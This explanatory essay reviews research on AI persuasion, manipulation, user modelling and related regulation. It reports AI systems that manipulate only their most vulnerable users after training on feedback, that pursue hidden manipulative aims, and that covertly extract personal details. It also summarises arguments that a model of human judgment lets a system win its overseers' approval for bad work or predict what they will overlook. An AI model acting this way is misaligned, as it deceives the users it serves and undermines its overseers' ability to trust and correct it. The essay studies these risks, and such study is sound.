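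Such targeting is hard to detect by sampling. If a model manipulates only 2% of its users, a reviewer who reads 20 random conversations has a 67% chance of seeing no manipulation. Williams and Carroll also tried extra safety training and used other language models to filter harmful responses. These measures helped in some settings but backfired in others, sometimes producing subtler manipulation.

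The researchers decided which simulated users were vulnerable and what would win their approval, so the experiment can't measure how often this would happen with real people. But there is some evidence that the basic incentive is real. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o that made it too flattering, and later said that a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings may have contributed.

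A model does not need much psychological sophistication to manipulate people. *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (Sabour, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial in which 233 people made financial decisions, such as what to buy, and emotional ones, such as how to resolve a conflict. AI systems with hidden aims shifted people's preferences towards harmful options. A system with only a manipulative aim could be as effective as one that also used established psychological strategies, but with so few participants, the trial could have missed a moderate difference between the two.

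### How much personal data adds to an argument

Experiments on political persuasion have been much larger. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports on 76,977 adults in the United Kingdom who each discussed a political issue with one of 19 language models, which argued for a particular position. They rated their agreement with that position from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, which lasted nine minutes on average. The effect is the difference between their final ratings and those of a control group that had no such conversation.

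The table shows how much several changes added to the effect, in points on the 100-point scale.

| Change | Added effect |
|---|---|
| Using personal information about the participant | 0.4 |
| Ten times as much computation in the model's initial training | 1.6 |
| Telling the model to use facts and evidence, instead of only to be persuasive | 2.3 |
| Choosing each reply with a model that predicts changes of belief (open models) | 2.3 |
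| A conversation instead of a 200-word message | 2.9 to 3.6 |
| The March 2025 version of GPT-4o instead of the August 2024 version | 3.5 |

The study in the fourth row comes closest to using prediction to influence people. Hackenburg and colleagues trained a model on earlier conversations to predict how much each reply would change a person's view. At every turn, a language model wrote at least 12 replies, and the participant saw the one predicted to be most persuasive. This made one small open model at least as persuasive as the older version of GPT-4o. The gain was only about 0.6 points for models that their developers had already trained extensively, possibly because their replies were more alike, which left less to choose from.

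The personal information included each participant's initial rating, a written explanation of it, and nine facts such as age and political party. The researchers tried putting some of this in the prompt, using it to fine-tune the language model, and giving it to the model that chose between replies. None of these methods added more than one point.

Personal information can only help to the extent that people respond differently to the same messages. If τ(m, i) is the effect of message m on person i, then

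gain from personalising = average over i of [max over m of τ(m, i)] − max over m of [average over i of τ(m, i)]

The first term is the average effect if each person receives the message that works best on them. The second is the average effect if everyone receives the single message that works best overall. Suppose message A moves younger people by 6 points and older people by 4, while message B moves them by 3 and 5, and the two groups are the same size. Sending A to everyone moves people by 5 points on average. Sending A to the young and B to the old raises this to only 5.5, even though the sender knows exactly how each group will respond. If A had no effect on older people, the best single message would be B, with an average effect of 4 points, and personalising would add 1.5.

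Even without personal information, a model could adapt to the participant by reading what she wrote and responding to her objections. The experiment therefore measured the effect of knowing more about her in advance. That effect was small, perhaps because people reveal much of what matters when they argue.

In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, Salvi and colleagues (2025) found that GPT-4 had a bigger advantage over people when it had personal information. They had 900 people debate online against either another person or GPT-4, and gave some of the opponents facts about the person they were debating, such as their age, education and political affiliation. GPT-4 with these facts was more persuasive than a human opponent in 64.4% of comparisons, excluding ties (odds of 1.81 to 1). Without the facts, its advantage over people was not statistically significant.

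This is weaker evidence for personalisation than it may seem. GPT-4's advantage was significant only when it had the personal data, but the difference between the two conditions could be due to chance, and the 95% confidence interval for the 81% ran from 26% to 161%. Hackenburg and colleagues had about 85 times as many participants and directly compared models with and without personal data. Both results could still be right, because the debates with GPT-4 were short and followed a fixed structure. They left room for fewer arguments, so choosing the right ones may have mattered more.

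### AI against debaters and canvassers

In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) tested newer models against people with much stronger skills and incentives, including elite debaters and canvassers. The debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. They chose the issues, had about eight hours of paid preparation, and could win prizes of up to £1,000. The canvassers worked for a British fundraising firm and had typically held about 10,000 conversations.

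The table shows the average change in agreement compared with people who chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics. The two AI figures are approximate because they combine several comparisons.

| Persuader | Effect in points |
|---|---|
| Randomly chosen online workers | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
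| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI limited to human speed and message length | about 10 |
| AI | about 13 |

Forty-three of the debaters returned for two four-hour coaching sessions with the AI that had beaten them. They could practise against it and see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. Their improvement was too small to be statistically significant. None of the 275 people tested had an estimated effect as large as the AI's average.

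The researchers also tested whether conversations could change behaviour. After talking to Claude Opus 4.6 or a canvasser, participants could donate any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children, a charity for which the canvassers' firm had raised more than £800,000. The AI raised the average donation by 21 pence and the canvassers by 7 pence. Giving away part of a small bonus is much easier than signing up for a monthly payment, so the AI's threefold advantage may not hold for ordinary fundraising.

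Most of the effects faded. In the 2025 experiments, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month. In the 2026 experiments, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 five to ten months later, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, too little to distinguish from zero. About four and a half months after the donation experiment, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new decision to donate.

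A campaign would therefore gain much more from conversations in the week before an election than from ones the previous winter. It would also have to get people to talk. The political conversations in the first of the 2026 experiments typically lasted 14 minutes, and the participants were paid. If only 5% of voters agreed to a conversation that moved them by 13 points, average opinion in the electorate would shift by 0.65 points. That could decide a very close referendum, but it is far from controlling public opinion.

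### A model of the person, or more arguments?

The speed test suggests that volume is a large part of the AI's advantage. Without limits, the AI wrote 294 words per message and replied in under a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words and took about 95 seconds. When the researchers limited the AI to about the same length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters. With these limits, participants' ratings of how strong its arguments were and how much they had learned both fell by about 12 points, and their sense of being understood fell by about 7.

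Hackenburg and colleagues attribute much of the advantage to the number of factual claims the AI made. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation without limits and about 12 with them. Across groups of people and AI systems, the number of claims explained 89% of the variation in persuasive effect.

But the number of claims can't be the whole explanation. Coaching raised the debaters' claims by 1.6 per conversation, or 54%, which implies that they made about 4.6 afterwards. The limited AI made about 12 and was no more persuasive. The AI was about 4 points more persuasive when it made 37 claims instead of 12, so one would expect a noticeable difference between 4.6 and 12 too. The debaters may have chosen better arguments or paid closer attention to the person they were talking to.

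The AI's claims did not have to be true to be persuasive. How much people suspected their partner of making things up was almost unrelated to the share of claims that were false (a correlation of 0.05). In the 2025 experiments, 62% of the newer GPT-4o's claims were accurate when its instructions emphasised facts and evidence, compared with 78% under other instructions. But telling one model to invent information did not make it more persuasive, so the errors were probably a by-product of making so many claims.

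Making many arguments can substitute for knowing the person. Suppose there are ten arguments for a policy, and each person finds exactly one of them convincing. Three arguments picked at random will include the right one 30% of the time, and nine will include it 90% of the time. A persuader who could perfectly predict the right argument would need only one. Hackenburg and colleagues mention this as one possible reason more claims persuade more people. The others are that each claim adds a little, or that people take a long list of arguments as a sign of a strong case.

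The evidence so far suggests that AI persuades people more effectively by supplying more arguments than by modelling the individual in advance, at least in long written conversations. It is still unclear how much the AI gains by adapting during the conversation. Researchers could test this by having it write each reply either for the person in the conversation or for someone else with the same opinion, using the same number of claims. If replies written for the person were no more persuasive, attention to the individual would be adding very little.

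### Personalised adverts and bank offers

An advert has room for only one or two arguments, so choosing the right one for each person could matter more than it does in a long conversation. The MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy (2025) describes an experiment in which Madhav Kumar and Anuj Kapoor tested personalised video adverts made with generative AI on more than 21,000 consumers. It reports that the adverts raised engagement by 6 to 9 percentage points compared with generic videos or personalised images, and that generative AI can cut production costs by about 90%. People who engage with an advert don't necessarily buy the product, and personalised videos may lose some of their appeal once all advertisers use them.

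There is less evidence on digital twins. *AI-Moderated Interviews for Market Research and Digital Twins Calibration* (2026) notes that little is known about how well they work in real marketing. Two field experiments at a bank, with about 330,000 customers in total, make up one of the few large tests. Researchers at Columbia Business School and the consultancy Oliver Wyman released preliminary results in September 2026, which Market Business News describes in *A bank tested AI customer twins for marketing*.

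In two experiments, a bank offered customers a credit card or encouraged them to have their wages paid into the bank. The bank's existing models helped select the customers. Digital twins built from account and spending records then helped choose how to present the offer to some of them, while the rest received the bank's usual messages. Customers whose messages were chosen with the twins' help took up the credit card 6% more often and moved their wages to the bank 25% more often.

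These are relative increases. If 2% of customers normally accepted the card, a 6% increase would raise that to 2.12%, or 12 more customers in every 10,000. The credit card result was only marginally statistically significant. Oliver Wyman funded the research and employs its first 12 authors, so the company has an interest in the outcome.

The bigger problem is that customers in the twins' group also received more varied messages. Variety alone could increase the response, for example because people notice new messages more than ones they have seen before. The experiments measured the effect of the whole new process, which may be all the bank needs to decide whether to keep it. But they can't show whether the twins captured anything about individual customers.

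To separate the two explanations, the bank would need a third group that receives the same variety of messages, assigned at random. The difference between this group and the twins' group would measure how much matching messages to customers adds. A fourth group, with messages matched by a simple rule based on age and income, would show whether the matching requires twins. This comparison matters because Peng and colleagues found that twins with hundreds of survey answers were hardly more accurate than twins with 14 demographic facts. Suppose 2.00% of customers accepted the card after the usual messages, 2.10% after random variety and 2.12% after messages chosen by twins. Five-sixths of the gain would then have come from variety, which the bank could have introduced without modelling its customers.

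## Should AI systems be built to model people closely?

Even if modelling each person in advance makes AI only slightly more persuasive today, more capable systems might make better use of their predictions about people. Some researchers have asked whether such systems should contain human models at all. A human model is any part of an AI system that represents how people think, choose or react.

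### The case for leaving people out

In 2019, Kumar and Garrabrant, of DeepMind and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued that safety researchers should put more effort into AI that works without human models. They were writing about artificial general intelligence, a hypothetical AI that could do most kinds of intellectual work. Most plans for making such a system safe use human models, because the system would learn what people want from what they say, do or approve of.

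Their first argument is about checking a system's work. Suppose engineers have an AI system design a transit network, test it on invented cities, and like the designs. They want good designs, but they can only observe whether the designs look good to them. If the system contains no information about what impresses engineers, a design that looks good probably is good. A system with a model of their judgment can also find bad designs that they will approve.

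For example, suppose 20% of possible designs are good, and the engineers approve 90% of the good ones and 10% of the bad ones. Then 69% of the approved designs are good. If the system learns to present bad designs so persuasively that the engineers approve 60% of them, that share falls to 27%. The engineers' approval is then much weaker evidence that a design is good, even though they are as careful as before.

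Leaving out human models doesn't remove this problem completely. Engineers who keep adjusting a system until they find no more flaws may end up with one whose flaws are hard to find. But Kumar and Garrabrant consider this a weaker pressure, because it acts only when engineers reject a design and change the system, whereas a system with a human model can favour the design more likely to win approval each time it compares two.

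Their second argument is that a programming error could do more harm in a system that models people. If someone accidentally reverses the sign of a system's goal, a puzzle-solving system will avoid solving puzzles, but a system built around an accurate model of human preferences will pursue what people most want to avoid. A system with the wrong goal could also use a psychological model to predict which of its actions people would overlook. Kumar and Garrabrant describe human modelling as "very close to human manipulation in design space", meaning that a small change could turn one into the other. The laboratory experiment by Dezfouli and colleagues is a simple example, because the program that steered people's choices was trained on a network that only predicted them. Chaos may prevent a manipulative system from planning far ahead, but the system could keep adjusting its actions as long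 as it stayed in contact with people.

Kumar and Garrabrant also mention that someone could manipulate a system that cares about human values by threatening those values, and that a sufficiently detailed model of a person might itself be able to suffer. They do not consider their arguments decisive.

### What a system ignorant of people would miss

The main difficulty, which Kumar and Garrabrant acknowledge, is telling such a system what to do. If the engineers ask for the shortest average journey time, the system might cut the night buses that a few hundred hospital cleaners depend on, or put an interchange where wheelchair users can't reach it. It would harm these people without deceiving anyone, because the instructions didn't mention their needs. A system with a good model of passengers could notice the omission or ask about it.

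Information about people is also hard to keep out of the problems given to AI systems. A transit problem reveals how far people are willing to walk, and even an abstract puzzle contains some information about whoever designed it.

*Garrabrant and Shah on human modeling in AGI* (Bensinger, 2021) is a conversation between Garrabrant and Rohin Shah, a DeepMind researcher who was more sceptical of the idea. Shah agreed that some tasks bring a system closer to manipulation than others, and preferred using AI for physics and engineering rather than sales and marketing. But he thought overseeing a system well might require giving it information about people.

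Developers can give an AI system feedback on its results alone or also on the steps that led to them. If a system designs a battery, it learns very little about people from tests of the battery, but comments on its reasoning show it what kinds of reasoning people accept. Shah guessed, with numbers made up for illustration, that such comments might increase the information about people tenfold in physics but by only 1% in marketing, where the task is already about people. Without such comments, the system might reach correct answers in ways that nobody understands. Garrabrant agreed that this was a risk, but argued that it was different enough from the risk of modelling people closely for researchers to work on both.

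Shah also doubted that a system's ignorance of people would protect them for long. A physics system that pursued goals of its own might seek more resources, and so have a reason to learn about the people who controlled them. It could learn quickly if it were far more intelligent than people, and nobody would have trained it to help them. He therefore considered the approach safer for systems somewhat more capable than people, but more frightening for systems far more capable.

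By 2021, Garrabrant's main reason for avoiding human models had become the difficulty of oversight. Developers might be able to detect and stop any reasoning about people, but it would be much harder to allow such reasoning while preventing manipulation. Suppose an AI medical assistant predicts that a patient will refuse a drug if she hears about a side effect first. It could use the same prediction to explain the side effect more clearly or to hide it.

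Much of the disagreement therefore depends on how well people will be able to inspect a system's reasoning, and Shah was the more optimistic about this. They agreed that useful scientific AI can work without modelling people, as AlphaFold does when it predicts protein structures. But AlphaFold does one task, and Shah expected general scientific reasoning to be much easier to learn from people than from scratch.

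### Learning values from imperfect choices

Armstrong and Mindermann showed that behaviour alone does not reveal preferences, so a system that learns what people value also needs a correct account of their mistakes.

Suppose Marta buys insurance with a low monthly price and a high excess, the amount she has to pay towards each claim. Her AI assistant starts with a 50% probability that she prefers this trade-off. If it assumes that people always choose what they prefer, it becomes certain that she does. But suppose 60% of people pick the lowest monthly price without reading further, and everyone else chooses the policy they prefer. Someone who wanted a low excess would then still make Marta's choice 60% of the time, so the probability that she wants a high one is 1/(1 + 0.6), or 62.5%.

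Watching her make the same choice for ten more years wouldn't change this figure, because someone who never reads the details would choose the same way every time. The assistant has to ask her or make sure she sees the excess before she chooses. An assistant with the wrong model of how she makes mistakes would have no reason to ask, and might buy her high-excess policies for her house and car too.

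Training a system to seek Marta's approval has the same weakness, since she may approve a policy without reading it. Kumar and Garrabrant distinguish what people would want after careful thought from proxies such as approval, and models of people capture the proxies. However, a model that includes Marta's habit of not reading policies is also what a dishonest insurer would want. A system that models human error better is therefore more helpful but also potentially more manipulative.

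### What language models infer from ordinary writing

Developers have already largely settled this question for general-purpose assistants by training them on human text. Kumar and Garrabrant expected AI trained on human text and video to be much more likely to develop models of humans than AI trained in an artificial world. Developers can still decide which tasks to give these assistants, how much they can store about each user, and whether to train them to win users' approval.

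*Beyond Memorization* (Staab, Vero and colleagues, 2023) measured what language models could infer about 520 Reddit users from 5,814 of their comments, testing eight attributes such as age, location and income. In one example, someone complains about waiting at a junction for a "hook turn", and GPT-4 infers that the writer lives in Melbourne, where drivers use this manoeuvre.

GPT-4's first guess matched 85.5% of the researchers' labels, ranging from 62.5% for income to 97.8% for sex. But the researchers had inferred these labels from the Reddit users' posts, and the users had not confirmed them. The test also included only labels the researchers were fairly sure of, which covered 1,066 of the 4,160 possible combinations of user and attribute. The result therefore shows that GPT-4 could infer most of what a careful human reader could, not that it could discover 85% of the facts about any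 Reddit user.

More importantly, the researchers estimate that GPT-4 needed about a hundredth of the money and a 240th of the time that people did. Deleting the obvious clues gave only partial protection. After a commercial tool removed places, ages, dates and similar details, GPT-4 still identified 55% of locations, down from 86%.

Staab and colleagues also simulated a chatbot that secretly tried to find out users' location, age and sex during friendly conversation. It was right 59.2% of the time, although the simulated users had instructions not to reveal this information. GPT-4 played both the chatbot and the users, so this is weak evidence about how much real people would give away.

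*Language Models Model Us* reports that GPT-3.5 could infer demographic facts from essays, and connects this ability to manipulation. A deceiver has to know what the listener will believe, because one unbelievable claim can lose the listener's trust. But personal information added little to persuasion in the largest experiment, so for now these inferences probably threaten people's privacy more than their independence of judgment.

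Newer systems can also show which posts led to an inference. *GraphProfiler* (Khan, He and colleagues, 2026) reports 86.7% accuracy in inferring eight personal attributes on the SynthPAI benchmark. Its system was not more accurate than strong methods that only read the text, but it cited supporting posts for more than 98% of its predictions. People could use these citations to find and delete the revealing posts without deleting their whole posting history.

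AI systems can sometimes identify people as well as infer their attributes. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, 2026) reports a test in which AI agents received descriptions of 338 users of the forum Hacker News, without names or other direct identifiers, and searched the web for them. The agents correctly identified 226 users and named the wrong person for 25, at a cost of $1 to $4 per user. But all 338 had publicly linked their accounts to their LinkedIn profiles, so they had probably been less careful than people who want to stay anonymous. In a more realistic test on partly redacted interviews with 33 scientists, the agents apparently identified nine and got two wrong.

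### The user model inside the network

An assistant's inferences about a user can affect its answers even if it doesn't report them. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) defines the user model as the inferences a language model makes about a user during their interaction. In one example, a user mentions lifting heavy weights at the gym, and the model fills in "male" when it has to complete a profile.

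Inferences about users can be useful. For example, a travel assistant that notices a user's tight budget can suggest cheaper hotels. *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?* (2026) describes inference as both central to personalisation and a privacy risk. *DAIQ* (2025), which examines how language models infer demographic facts from people's questions, warns that other software may store these guesses in profiles that people can't inspect, correct or opt out of.

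Researchers have to find the user model before they can let people see it. In 2024, Chen and colleagues trained probes on the language model Llama-2-Chat-13B. Probes are simple formulas that predict an attribute from a network's internal numbers. These probes identified users' age, gender, education and social class with 94% to 98% accuracy. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) compares these results with a baseline that uses only the words and letter sequences in the conversations, without a language model. The baseline matched the probe's 98% accuracy for age and scored 92% for gender, compared with the probe's 94%. The probes' accuracy therefore can't show that the network had formed a model of its user, though the network may have formed one.

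Better evidence comes from changing the internal numbers and observing the effect. Holmov, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation*, used two copies of the same language model. The first copy reads a conversation. The second receives only a multiple-choice question about the user, such as their level of education. A trained table of numbers, A, compresses the first copy's internal state h₁ into a list v of 128 numbers, and another, B, adds this information to the second copy's state h₂:

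v = Ah₁, and h₂ becomes h₂ + Bv

Training adjusts A and B until the second copy gives each answer nearly the same probability as the model does after reading the conversation. The list v then contains much of what the model would answer about the user, whether or not those answers are true.

Holmov and colleagues then edited the list, for example to change "male" to "female". These edits changed 78% of Llama-3.1-8B's answers about the chosen attribute, compared with 13% for random edits of the same size. They also changed 37% of its answers about other attributes, so they were far from precise.

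They also found that probes trained on explicit statements about users worked badly on natural conversations, with the F1 score falling from 0.99 to 0.43 for the same model. *Encoded Early, Used Late* (2026) cites earlier findings that the information researchers can read from a network often doesn't affect its output. A dashboard that showed users what an assistant had inferred about them could therefore be wrong, or could show guesses that didn't affect the answers.

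Changing the user's inferred intentions also changed whether the models refused the same harmful request. This supports Shah's view that safe behaviour can require some understanding of people, because a question about poisons may come from a nurse or a poisoner. But it also means that someone who gives a false impression of their intentions may get help that the model would otherwise refuse.

These methods give some support to Shah's optimism about oversight. *Predictive Concept Decoders* (2025) describes another tool that recovers user attributes and can reveal when a model has used a hint without disclosing it. However, knowing that an assistant has classified a user as lonely does not show whether it will use this to comfort her or to keep her talking. Garrabrant's problem of distinguishing human modelling from manipulation remains unsolved.

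### Rules on manipulation

The main rules on manipulation concern its effects rather than how closely a system models people. Since February 2025, the European Union's AI Act has banned some systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. The ban applies only if the system materially distorts people's behaviour, or aims to, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. People must also make a decision they would not otherwise have made, and significant harm must result or be reasonably likely. The Act also bans systems that exploit people's age, disability or social or economic situation in harmful ways.

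These conditions exclude a lot of influence. A chatbot that sells a €5 subscription with a false story is deceptive but might not cause significant harm. One that changes votes with a long list of honest arguments might not be using a forbidden technique. The Act also says that ordinary, lawful advertising should not count as harmful manipulation.

It can also be hard to prove that someone would have decided differently. Suppose 3% of a bank's customers would take out a ruinous loan without talking to its chatbot, and 5% would after talking to it. If 10,000 customers talk to the chatbot and it never dissuades anyone from borrowing, it caused about 200 of their 500 loans, but nobody can tell which 200. Estimating even the total would take a randomised experiment or a good substitute, as it does when measuring the extra sales from an advert.

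The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, lists harmful manipulation among four risks that makers of the most advanced models should assess, and mentions personalised targeting as one method. Google and OpenAI have both signed the code.

The two companies treat manipulation differently in their safety rules. In September 2025, Google DeepMind added a threshold for harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework, which links certain capabilities to extra precautions. A model reaches the threshold if people could misuse it to change beliefs and behaviour systematically and substantially in high-stakes situations, causing severe harm on a large scale. A model could therefore harm many individuals without reaching the threshold.

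OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, from 2023, listed persuasion among the capabilities to track. A model would have received a "high" rating if its content could be as persuasive as a presidential candidate. OpenAI removed the category in April 2025 and said it would deal with persuasion through its rules for model behaviour, restrictions on political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse. These measures can stop a campaign that OpenAI detects, but they do not set a level of persuasive ability at which a model would need extra safeguards before release.

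The International AI Safety Report 2026, written by a large group of experts led by computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, concluded that AI-generated content can be as effective as human-written content at changing beliefs in experiments. It found that people had used AI for manipulation in the real world, but not yet widely. The report summarises evidence and does not set rules, and it was published before the results in which AI out-persuaded elite debaters. Counts of known cases may also be too low, because people who are successfully manipulated are unlikely to report it.

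Williams and Carroll found models that manipulated only the most vulnerable users. Companies that test for manipulation by measuring the average change in belief could miss this pattern. If a model shifts the beliefs of 2% of people by 50 points and has no effect on the rest, the average change is one point. To detect this, a test would have to include enough people from each vulnerable group and report their results separately.
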